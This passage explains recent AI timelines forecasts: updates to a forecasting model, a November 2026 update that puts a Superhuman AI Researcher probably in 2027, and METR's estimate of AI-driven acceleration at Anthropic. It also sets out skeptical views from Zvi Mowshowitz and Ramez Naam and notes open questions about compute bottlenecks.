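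Since August the model has also simulated the training run of the leading AI, because a company must train a new model before it can benefit from many software improvements, and this takes time and chips. Adding this step made very fast acceleration less likely in the model, and it lets the authors estimate what would happen if governments restricted compute. But in August, Brendan Halstead noted that nobody had updated the compute figures since December and that he now expected higher spending on data centres, which would make the predicted dates earlier.

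#### The November update and its condition

In their November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters all now think a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI, will probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

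These dates assume that nobody substantially slows AI development on purpose. The August forecasts were also for progress "as fast as is technically feasible". Before then, the forecasters had not agreed on whether to allow for government intervention, so the earlier medians are not strictly comparable with the August ones. Predicting when such an AI will actually appear also requires estimating how likely a deliberate slowdown is and how long it would last.

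Others are more cautious about the same evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on time horizons greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. He cites internal OpenAI data showing that the length of real tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied. These data are closer to the work that has to be automated, but METR's estimate covers the overall pace of progress at a company, which can rise even if AI completes only short tasks.

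It is also unclear how far compute limits the acceleration METR measured. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further, but Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check how close the company is to running short of chips for experiments. A forecast that extends the current acceleration through 2027 assumes the company will not run short during that time.
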